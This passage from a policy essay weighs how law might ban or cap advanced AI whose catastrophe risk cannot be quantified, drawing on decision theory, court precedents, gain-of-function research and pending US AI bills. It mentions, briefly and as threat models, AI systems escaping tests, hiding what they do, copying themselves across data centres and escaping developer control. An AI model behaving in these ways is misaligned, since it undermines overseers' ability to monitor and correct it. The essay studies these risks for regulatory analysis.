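Reducing the range to a single number does not avoid the second row, because the result depends on the method. The simple midpoint of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%. If every power of ten in the range is equally likely, the average is 1.4% and the median is 0.3%. Only the first two figures favour a ban, and the evidence gives no reason to choose one of the three over the others. Sunstein makes the same criticism of the old principle that people who know nothing about the probabilities should treat them all as equal.

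Some economists deny that any risk is unquantifiable. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they attached a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. On this view, a legislator who votes to ban the system thinks the risk is above 1%. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs have good evidence. The reply seems right at least for a law, because a developer who faces prison is entitled to a better reason than a legislator's hunch, even if the legislator needs some hunch in order to vote.

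### Planning for the worst

An agency that leaves a catastrophe out of its calculations because nobody can quantify the risk in effect treats its probability as zero. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that this can seriously distort the analysis. One alternative is a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities.

The best-known rule of this kind is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of running the system is a catastrophe. The worst outcome of a ban, if it works, is the loss of $1 trillion of benefits. Maximin therefore favours the ban, whether the risk of catastrophe is one in ten or one in ten billion.

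The economist John Harsanyi thought this made maximin absurd. In a 1975 paper, he imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Someone who followed maximin would have to take the bad job, and could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

Sunstein thinks Harsanyi's objection to maximin is weaker than it looks, because Harsanyi's traveller knows that plane crashes are very rare, and maximin is meant for people who know nothing about the probabilities. But he accepts that the objection works where people know the probability is small. If they know that a terrible outcome has a chance of between 0.02% and 0.05%, a strict maximin rule would still require them to give up almost anything to avoid it. The objection therefore has some force against a ban on a system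 whose risk is between 0.01% and 10%, since part of that range is small.

Maximin can also bankrupt a society that faces many dangers. Suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and 20 very bad but survivable dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. Sunstein points out that if it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the dangers that are very likely to happen. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) had earlier called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, while defending it in some special cases.

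Minimax regret, a related rule, gives more weight to forgone benefits. It favours the option with the smallest possible regret, where regret is how much better another choice would have turned out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates maximin's caution with a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on the outcome, and one worth 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option, to avoid the 5. Minimax regret would pick the second, because its largest possible regret is 1, compared with 8 for the first. In the AI example, though, both rules favour the ban, because its largest possible regret is a lost $1 trillion, compared with about $100 trillion for running the system.

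### Gardiner's conditions

Defenders of maximin usually limit it to certain situations. John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, thought it made most sense when three conditions held together: people lack reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the bad outcome is unacceptable. Gardiner (2004) used these conditions to defend precaution on climate change. In 2006, Gardiner called the result a core precautionary principle and added that the threat must be realistic.

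His example is a choice between two offers. The first gets you either $100 or a bullet, and the second gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, and an extra $50 doesn't matter much to you, the second offer is plainly better. Harsanyi's traveller, by contrast, knows the risk of a crash is tiny and cares a lot about the better job, so Gardiner's principle doesn't require him to stay in New York.

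For advanced AI, the argument is mostly about the second condition. Gardiner thought climate policy met it because stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. He quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that at this price Americans would double their incomes in 2062 instead of 2060. Giving up $1 trillion a year in AI benefits also looks bearable by that measure, since it is less than 1% of world production. But people who expect AI to cure cancer or double the rate of economic growth would be giving up far more, and they care about it.

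Sunstein suspects that the principle is trivial when its conditions are fully met, since avoiding a possible catastrophe is an obvious choice if it means giving up almost nothing. Disputes arise because precaution means giving up a lot, and he says that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner answers that many critics of precaution are really disputing whether the conditions hold in a particular case. That makes the principle less trivial, since people can use it to identify what to argue about, but they can't use it to determine how large the gains from AI will be.

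Other philosophers doubt that any single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, argues that the varied habits of careful navigators match our intuitions better than his principle does. Stewart, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends proofs that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other reasonable decision rules. Defenders had argued that the original proofs didn't apply when the probabilities were unknown, but Stewart shows that they can.

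Sunstein's own proposal, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, is looser. Under it, regulators should take special measures against a possible catastrophe even when they can't estimate its probability, but they should still consider how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what they would lose by preventing it. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, a ban would be silly, and regulators can see that without knowing the probabilities. Where the threat of catastrophe is genuine and waiting to learn more would be unwise, Sunstein favours strong protection and accepts that regulators may end up taking too many precautions.

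### A ban can be dangerous too

All of these rules assume that the ban itself is safe. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that this assumption lets the precautionary principle forbid opposite actions. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an action, it can also rule out the precaution, because someone can nearly always describe how the precaution could end in catastrophe. For example, a ban on advanced AI might leave the world without a vaccine that would have stopped a terrible pandemic.

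Broughel raises a more immediate version of this worry in *Rules for Robots*, which is that a ban that stops well-intentioned companies may let rogue states or terrorist groups take the lead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% if the leading companies build a system. A ban that everybody obeyed would reduce that risk to nearly zero. But if there is a 50% chance that a careless rival builds the system anyway, and the rival's system would carry a 6% risk, the ban raises the total risk to 3%.

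Manson's point defeats any rule that reacts to every conceivable catastrophe. It is a weaker objection to Gardiner's principle, which counts only realistic threats and requires the safer option to have a worst case that people can accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply from defenders of precaution, who say the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is probably true of most chemicals, but it is less obvious for AI, where the careless rival is also a realistic threat. Gardiner's principle then has no safe option to recommend, and supporters of a ban have to compare two uncertain risks. They can do that without knowing either risk exactly, if they have good reason to think the ban would make a catastrophe less likely overall.

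### Ruin and tiny probabilities

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes the most sweeping argument for a ban. It distinguishes ruin, meaning total and permanent harm, from other kinds of harm. A gambler who loses half his money can try to win it back, but one who loses everything can't keep betting.

Part of their argument is that small risks of ruin add up when repeated. A one in 10,000 chance of ruin may seem reasonable once, but then it seems equally reasonable the next time. After about 7,000 such gambles, the chance of ruin is 50%, and it keeps climbing towards certainty. This is a good argument against judging each training run in isolation. It doesn't show that ruin is inevitable, though, because developers may learn to reduce the risk. If each gamble were half as risky as the one before, the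 total risk would never exceed two in 10,000.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm from ruin lasts forever and is therefore infinite. Any probability of an infinite loss, however small, outweighs every possible benefit, so the break-even probability is zero and nobody has to estimate anything. But Manson's objection applies here, because a world without advanced AI also has some chance of ending, perhaps in a pandemic that AI could have prevented. Both choices then carry an infinite expected loss, and comparing those losses cannot show which choice is better.

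They avoid some of the trouble by restricting the principle to harm that can spread across the whole world. An accident at a nuclear plant does mostly local damage, so they would let governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants. In their view, analysts can often tell whether harm could spread even if they can't tell how likely it is. Whether harm could spread is a useful question to ask about AI too, since software that copies itself between data centres could spread.

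Genetically modified crops are an awkward example, however. Farmers have planted them since the 1990s without a global disaster, and Sunstein says that both the crops and nuclear power now look "badly out of date" as cases for precaution. Taleb and colleagues reject this reasoning because a good record can't rule out ruin. They have a point, since a few decades without disaster are weak evidence about a very small yearly risk. But if no record could count as evidence of safety, a legislature would have no way to learn that a ban had been a mistake.

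Distrust of disaster predictions can be a reason for the government to do more, although people who distrust them often conclude that it should do less. Suppose the estimates for a system run from 0.1% to 1%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average is about 0.4%, below the break-even probability of 1%. If people then trust the models less and widen the range to 0.01% to 10%, the median stays the same but the average rises to about 1.4%, because the new high estimates raise it far more than the new low ones reduce it.

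Broughel worries about arguments in which a large enough harm can justify anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story by Nick Bostrom in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to pay, the mugger can promise more. The break-even formula has the same weakness, because anyone can bring the break-even probability close to zero by naming a big enough loss. To avoid "chasing phantom risks", Broughel would require evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed law would solve it.

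The objection is very strong against arguments that rest on an infinite loss, but much weaker against a probability range that starts at 0.01%. Lewis (2023), in "Most*, small probabilities aren't pascalian", points out that people routinely act to prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. Someone who refuses to board a plane with a one in 10,000 chance of crashing isn't falling for Pascal's mugging. The objection's force here depends on whether the evidence supports 0.01% as the bottom of the range or someone chose that figure because it sounded modest.

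Broughel's demand for evidence is reasonable if it means evidence about the steps that lead to a catastrophe, such as AI systems escaping from tests or hiding what they are doing. It would be unreasonable to require an example of the catastrophe itself, because no extinction risk could meet that standard.

### What courts have required

Judges have been deciding for 50 years when regulators may act on a risk that cannot be quantified. The three best-known cases concern petrol, benzene and animal feed. A Lawfare article notes that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without being able to quantify the risks fully, although it considers the uncertainty about AI greater.

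In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The law covered fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the manufacturers said the agency had to prove that lead from cars had hurt people. That was very hard to prove because people also took in lead from food, water and paint. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of a harm, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can be enough. Where the evidence was uncertain because it was at the frontiers of science, the court would not require "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

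Under the break-even formula, too, a larger loss lowers the probability needed to justify action. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for this principle and applies the principle to AI. The agency's caution about lead turned out to be right. Between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third as refiners put less lead in petrol.

Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court was stricter in the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It knew that benzene caused leukaemia at much higher levels and, since nobody had found a safe level, it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could manage. The Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion, which four justices supported, said the agency first had to show that the old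 limit more likely than not left workers at significant risk. As examples, it said a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would not be significant, but a one in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might be. The agency didn't need an exact figure and could make cautious assumptions. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling made workers bear the burden of the scientific uncertainty.

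In 1987 the agency estimated that the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths among every 1,000 workers exposed at that level for a whole career. It then set the limit at one part per million again, seven years after the Court had demanded an estimate. Workers had gone without the lower limit in the meantime.

An AI agency might pass the Benzene test fairly easily if it could defend its range. At 0.01% a year, an extinction risk would give each person a 0.45% chance of being killed over a 45-year career, more than four times the Court's one in 1,000. But a significant risk can be below the break-even probability, so a ban could pass the test and still do more harm than good. The test also comes from a statute about workplaces. Congress can ban something without finding a significant risk, as it did for cancer-causing additives in the Delaney Clause.

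European judges apply their own test to the EU's political institutions. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people, which could make a related hospital drug useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition did not think the evidence justified a ban. Pfizer, the only maker of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

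The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. It said the institutions could act before the harm was certain or the risk fully measured, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rested on conjecture. They needed a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed, and they could reject their own experts' advice only for reasons of at least the same scientific quality. A European ban on superintelligence could therefore survive without an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but not if it were supported only by a thought experiment.

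*Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2017) argues for giving agencies more freedom than the Benzene ruling does. When the evidence offers no reason to prefer one option to another, an agency still has to choose, and it may be rational to choose arbitrarily. Judges should then accept the choice. Such deference makes sense for a detail such as whether a compute threshold should be 10^25 or 2 × 10^25 operations. It is much harder to accept for the decision whether to have a ban at all, because the people who lose by a ban will want to know why it was imposed.

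### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The US government tried to answer this question for risky virus research with better estimates. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape.

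In October 2014, after a series of accidents with anthrax and flu in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause covered only government money, but it worked like a conduct ban because it applied to a type of experiment, however careful the laboratory was. It was meant to last while experts assessed the risks and benefits.

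The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the pandemic risk that December. American high-security laboratories had reported four staff infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%, which gave a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory did the work. The pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

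Fouchier replied that these figures didn't apply to a laboratory like his, which had extra layers of containment and vaccinated its staff. He put the risk at about one pandemic in 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a pandemic from one laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% | One in 33 billion |
| Compared with a cap of one in a million | 100 to 1,000 times too high | About 33,000 times below it |
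| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 200 to 1.4 million | At most 0.04 |

The last figure assumes that Fouchier's very rare pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people. If a year of this research saved 100 lives on average, it would be well worth doing by his estimate, but by the other estimate it would cause more deaths than it prevented. Both sides had data and relevant expertise, and their subject was far more familiar than superintelligence, but their estimates still differed by a factor of at least three million.

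Fouchier's number is harder to believe, because even a small chance that his argument is wrong would add more risk than he estimated. If there is a one in ten chance that he is wrong and the lowest rival estimate is right, the risk is about one in 100,000, which is ten times the cap. But Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the record of many different laboratories, and a better-run laboratory may well be safer than average.

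The government commissioned a study from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which delivered a report of about 1,000 pages in 2016. Gryphon had too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to estimate absolute probabilities reliably, so it mostly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of ordinary ones. This helped identify the most worrying experiments, but it couldn't show whether any of them met a cap, because Gryphon had no reliable estimate of the risk from ordinary viruses.

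The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual projects. A panel would ask whether the virus was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risks. Officials went back to a qualitative standard because three years of study had not produced a number they were willing to use. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects, and critics complained that funding officials were sending it too few.

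On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an order that moved policy back towards a ban. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended such research elsewhere until the White House had written a new policy. The order covers experiments that could have "significant societal consequences" and that, for example, make a pathogen more harmful or help it resist treatment. Officials had to decide which projects fitted this description, and that summer the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens, including some on tuberculosis. The White House had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September 2025 deadline.

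The disagreement over benefits may have mattered as much as the one over accidents. Lipsitch and other critics argued that scientists could learn most of what they needed from safer experiments, such as studies of single virus proteins. If they were right, society would lose little from a ban, and Gardiner's second condition was met even though nobody knew the risk. Supporters of the research replied that without it the world would be less prepared for a natural pandemic, so they too could appeal to precaution. An outside expert is likely to get further in judging whether a safer experiment would give the same information than in judging the chance of a pandemic in 33 billion years.

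### What a ban would need

Almost everyone agrees that a catastrophe must be a realistic possibility to justify a ban. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster says this is the only point on which all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree, and the European court required the Council to meet this condition. The harm should also be irreversible and very large. Broughel, who is generally hostile to regulating AI, accepts strict limits on risks that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. These writers also expect regulators to check that a ban wouldn't create a greater danger than it removes, except for Taleb and colleagues, who say little about this.

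They disagree about how likely the catastrophe has to be and whether large benefits can outweigh it.

| | How likely must the catastrophe be? | Can large benefits outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| Taleb and colleagues | Any genuine risk of global ruin is enough | No |
| Gardiner | Realistic, even if the probability is unknown | Yes, since the principle applies only if people care little about the gains |
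| Sunstein | Realistic, even if the probability is unknown | Yes |
| Broughel | Fairly likely | Yes |

They also differ on who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Taleb and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk, while the Benzene ruling put it on the government. If a system's risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, that choice alone may decide whether it is banned.

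Taleb and colleagues would forbid the system. Broughel would probably let it run until someone showed that the true figure was near the top of the range. Gardiner's and Sunstein's answers depend largely on what would happen to the $1 trillion of yearly benefits. If most of those benefits could come from weaker and safer systems, or would arrive a few years later anyway, both have good reason to support a ban. If the ban would deprive the world of a cure for cancer, Gardiner's principle no longer applies, and Sunstein would have regulators weigh the lost cure against a catastrophe whose probability they don't know.

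## Can one law combine a ban with a cap?

A legislature that can't tell whether a system's yearly risk is 0.01% or 10% can ban the system for now and state what would lift the ban. Most proposals for frontier AI mix the two forms in a similar way. They differ mainly in who has to prove what, which determines what happens when nobody can provide the proof. The clauses in the table are invented.

| Combination | Invented clause | Who has to prove what | If nobody can prove anything |
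|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with a lifting condition | Train no superintelligence until AI scientists broadly agree that it would be safe | Supporters of superintelligence have to persuade the scientists | All superintelligence stays banned |
| Licensing | Train no frontier system without a permit, which requires proof of safety | Each developer has to persuade the regulator about its own system | The developer gets no permit |
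| Short list of bans | Release no AI system that copies itself to other people's computers, and assess the risk of everything else | A prosecutor has to prove a forbidden act, and the developer has to assess the rest | The listed acts stay banned, and the rest depends on who has the burden of proof |

### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The ban would cover AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate about the statement.

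Stuart Russell, who signed it, replied to critics that it was a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. He said it was not a ban in the usual sense.

Russell's description fits the first condition well. No developer can reduce the risk to zero, so a scientist who calls superintelligence safe must mean that the risk is low enough. Suppose 100 scientists all estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000. Forty of them would accept a risk of up to one in 10,000, but the other 60 would accept no more than one in a million. They would agree on the size of the risk but have no consensus that superintelligence is safe. If the law required 90 of them to agree, the ban would last until the risk fell to a level that all but the ten strictest would accept.

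The first condition is therefore a probability cap that doesn't specify a number. It is also harder to meet than an ordinary cap because it covers all superintelligence, so a company with an unusually safe design can't apply for an exemption. Because the condition says development "will" be safe, scientists also have to predict what developers would do. If a safe method existed but careless companies were likely to ignore it, scientists could not honestly say that development will be safe. They might need a licensing law to be in place before they could agree to lift the ban.

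The second condition requires the public's consent, which is separate from a cap on risk. People might reject superintelligence because they expect it to take their jobs, even if every scientist thought it was safe. A developer who took all the safety measures Russell could ask for would still need that consent. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a professor at MIT, said in the debate that 95% of Americans in a new poll did not want a race to superintelligence. That is strong evidence that the public opposes a race, but some of those people might accept slower development under strict rules.

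A ban that lifts when a condition is met can last a long time if the people it restricts can't meet the condition themselves. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of highly radioactive waste. A company could not meet this condition by designing a safer reactor, because it depended on the federal government. In 2025 the law was still in force, and the United States had no permanent disposal site for the waste from its nuclear power plants.

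Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate, gave a different reason why the statement's condition might be impossible to meet. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI. He thinks researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it, and would have to build at least large parts of it in a controlled setting. A ban would therefore have to exempt an approved group to do this research. That group, perhaps a cartel of governments, would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball considers dangerous in itself.

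The argument is strong against a ban with no research exemption. It is weaker if scientists can learn a lot from systems well short of superintelligence, for example by testing whether their methods of control keep working as models improve. Failure on weaker models would show that the condition is unmet without anyone having to build a stronger one. Success would be less conclusive, because the methods might fail only at a level nobody had tested. The question does not arise under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because its ban would be permanent (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

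### A permit for each system

The model cap is already a form of licensing. A legislature could keep the cap's procedure and replace its number with a word such as "safe".

Tegmark ended up defending something like a law that combines a ban with a cap. Ball had objected that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people want. His example was an AI that has solved the great open problems of mathematics, outperforms every lawyer and programmer, and speeds up research in many sciences, including AI. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark.

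Tegmark answered that the law didn't need to define superintelligence. If credible experts thought a system might cause harm, its developer would have to show that the system wouldn't, for instance, teach terrorists to make biological weapons. The developer of a very powerful system would also have to show that it could keep the system under control. Independent experts with no money at stake would weigh the harms against the benefits. A company that failed to persuade them could return with better evidence. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban.

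Tegmark's best argument comes from thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects around 1960. He said that banning medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would be a poor response, because the next drug might damage their kidneys. If companies have to show that a drug is safe, regulators don't need to predict every way it could be harmful.

Tegmark wrongly described thalidomide as an American disaster with over 100,000 victims, but the real history supports him better. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it. Before she had any suspicion of birth defects, she thought the company's evidence of safety was thin, and she kept asking for more until doctors abroad discovered the harm.

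Kelsey had to keep asking because American law then let a new drug onto the market automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. Drafters of an AI licensing law also have to decide what happens when the regulator misses a deadline, since a regulator with too few experts will often run out of time. If the license is then granted automatically, a developer can get one without proving its case, even if the law gives it the burden of proof.

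Ball's best reply was that nobody can prove a negative. The FAA asks Boeing for positive statements that someone can check, such as that a turbine blade has a certain chemistry and meets a certain technical standard, rather than proof that an aircraft will never crash. Further rules cover the blade's manufacturer, including how it manages risk and who is responsible for it. Tegmark agreed with all of this but thought the government mainly wanted to know the overall result, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure, and that companies could work out how to achieve it.

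Both men are partly right about aviation, where regulators set a target for the overall result as well as rules for the parts. With AI, though, Tegmark's target for the overall result is close to a probability cap, and no test can show that a system meets a strict one. Ball's checkable statements require parts that engineers understand, and nobody can yet write a standard for the part of a neural network that makes it obey instructions. Tegmark would make developers wait until somebody can, while Ball would let them continue. Ball said he suspected that the leading companies wouldn't release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government.

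Drug regulation also differs from a cap on catastrophe risk because drug trials limit the harm. A trial gives a new drug to perhaps 3,000 people, and if the drug is dangerous, the harm mostly stops with them. There is no comparable small trial for an AI takeover. The FDA also accepts more than a tiny risk in some cases. It approves cancer drugs that kill some patients because the patients have agreed to the risk and might die sooner without the drug, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people who never agreed to the risk.

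When the host asked for a probability of doom, Ball said 0.01%. He later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Spread evenly over a century, 0.01% would be one in a million per year, so even an opponent's figure would put all AI systems together right at the model cap.

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which Ball (2025) drafted as an alternative to licensing, would have required developers to disclose more about frontier systems, relied on the common law to hold them responsible, and set a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. Under the common law, an injured person usually has to prove in court that a company caused the injury. That may work well for a faulty medical chatbot, but it can't work for extinction, and a company that caused a million deaths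 could pay only a fraction of the damages.

### A few forbidden acts

Biologists tried the third combination in the 1970s. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined the DNA of different species, because nobody knew whether the resulting organisms would be dangerous. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the laboratories it funded. The rules banned six kinds of work, including experiments with genes for potent toxins and the deliberate release of altered organisms. Other experiments could go ahead under one of four levels of containment, which were stricter for experiments that seemed riskier.

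Officials sorted experiments into classes by how dangerous they judged them to be, without anyone having to estimate a probability, and a scientist who wanted to use a lower level of containment had to justify it. From 1978 the NIH allowed exceptions to the bans, and over the next few years it relaxed most of the rules as experiments continued without harming anyone. Officials could learn from experience because laboratories did thousands of these experiments, and an accident with one of the milder organisms would probably have been small. The AI Futures Project's plan similarly starts with limits on conduct and works towards a limit on risk.

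It is easiest to decide what to ban when the banned act has little value, such as training a model specifically to design pandemic viruses. The decision is much harder for an AI that designs better AI, because it may be among the most dangerous systems and also among the most valuable. Society would lose the benefits if the law banned it, but allowing it would make its safety depend on a risk assessment that nobody knows how to do well.

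The EU's AI Act contains both parts, although none of the uses it bans is a step towards superintelligence. It forbids a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include catastrophes.

### Companies set their own limits

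California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company chooses the thresholds at which it would consider a model capable of posing a catastrophic risk, and explains in its framework what it would do if a model reached them. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework or for making false statements about the risk, but not for choosing a lenient framework and following it.

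*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents California's approach as a response to a dilemma. Acting too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. California therefore lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and uses the law to obtain evidence about them. This is a sensible way to learn about incidents that happen often enough to study, but protection against catastrophe depends on the companies' own choices until a legislature uses the evidence to pass a stronger law.

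New York came closer to a general standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this clause and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

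These laws set numerical thresholds for the harm but not for its likelihood. California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of ten separate incidents would not meet California's definition. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 left out the single-incident condition. Without a threshold for likelihood, a lawyer could argue that a one in 1,000 chance of 60 deaths is material, or that it isn't.

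Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs has to define its own criteria for accepting a systemic risk, justify them, and leave a safety margin. The criteria are usually tiers based on what the model can do, and a company may add estimates of risk. If the risk is unacceptable by those criteria, the company may not go ahead.

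The code is therefore structured like a cap, but each company proposes its own limit. One company could set the limit at "one in a million per year", and another could say that its model must not give substantial help to a novice building a biological weapon. The company also has the first burden of proof, since it has to explain to the European Commission why its criteria are good enough. But a company that finds its criteria inconvenient can propose new ones, which it couldn't do with a number in a statute.

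### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. Each would also leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could add a ban or a numerical cap.

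Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of licensing. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to verify the model's safety. This puts the burden on the developer, but the permit applies to release. If the greatest danger comes from a model that a company trains and uses internally, the permit may come too late.

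The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal use. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. Maloy said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. The law's strictness would depend on the standards, which officials could write as a list of forbidden abilities, a set of required tests or a limit on risk.

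Under the July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's safeguards are good enough if the anticipated benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. This puts the break-even test into a statute, where it acts as a risk cap that rises with the model's value.

| Benefits of the model per year | Loss from the catastrophe | Highest acceptable chance per year |
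|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 trillion | One in 10,000 |
| $1 trillion | $100 trillion | 1% |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | No limit, since the benefits exceed even a certain loss |

The last row is a problem because the bill counts $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe. Read literally, the test would allow a model that caused such a disaster every year, as long as it earned enough. The test also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the benefits, which are as uncertain as the risk. But unlike a fixed cap, the test takes the benefits into account.

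A licensed outside organisation would apply the test to the largest developers at least every six months. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire one, denying it access or failing to respond to its recommendations, but it lists no penalty for running a model that fails the test. The regulator could write rules on corrective action, but the bill's main tool for stopping a dangerous model is an emergency order, which has a different test and burden of proof.

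### How soon is "imminent"?

Under the July text, the commerce secretary may suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only with a fresh finding. A developer that objects can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). So the government has the burden of proof, while under the MONITOR Act the developer must get approval first. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

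Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would make it harder for the government to block a model. Politico published the draft in October 2026, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises its test. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

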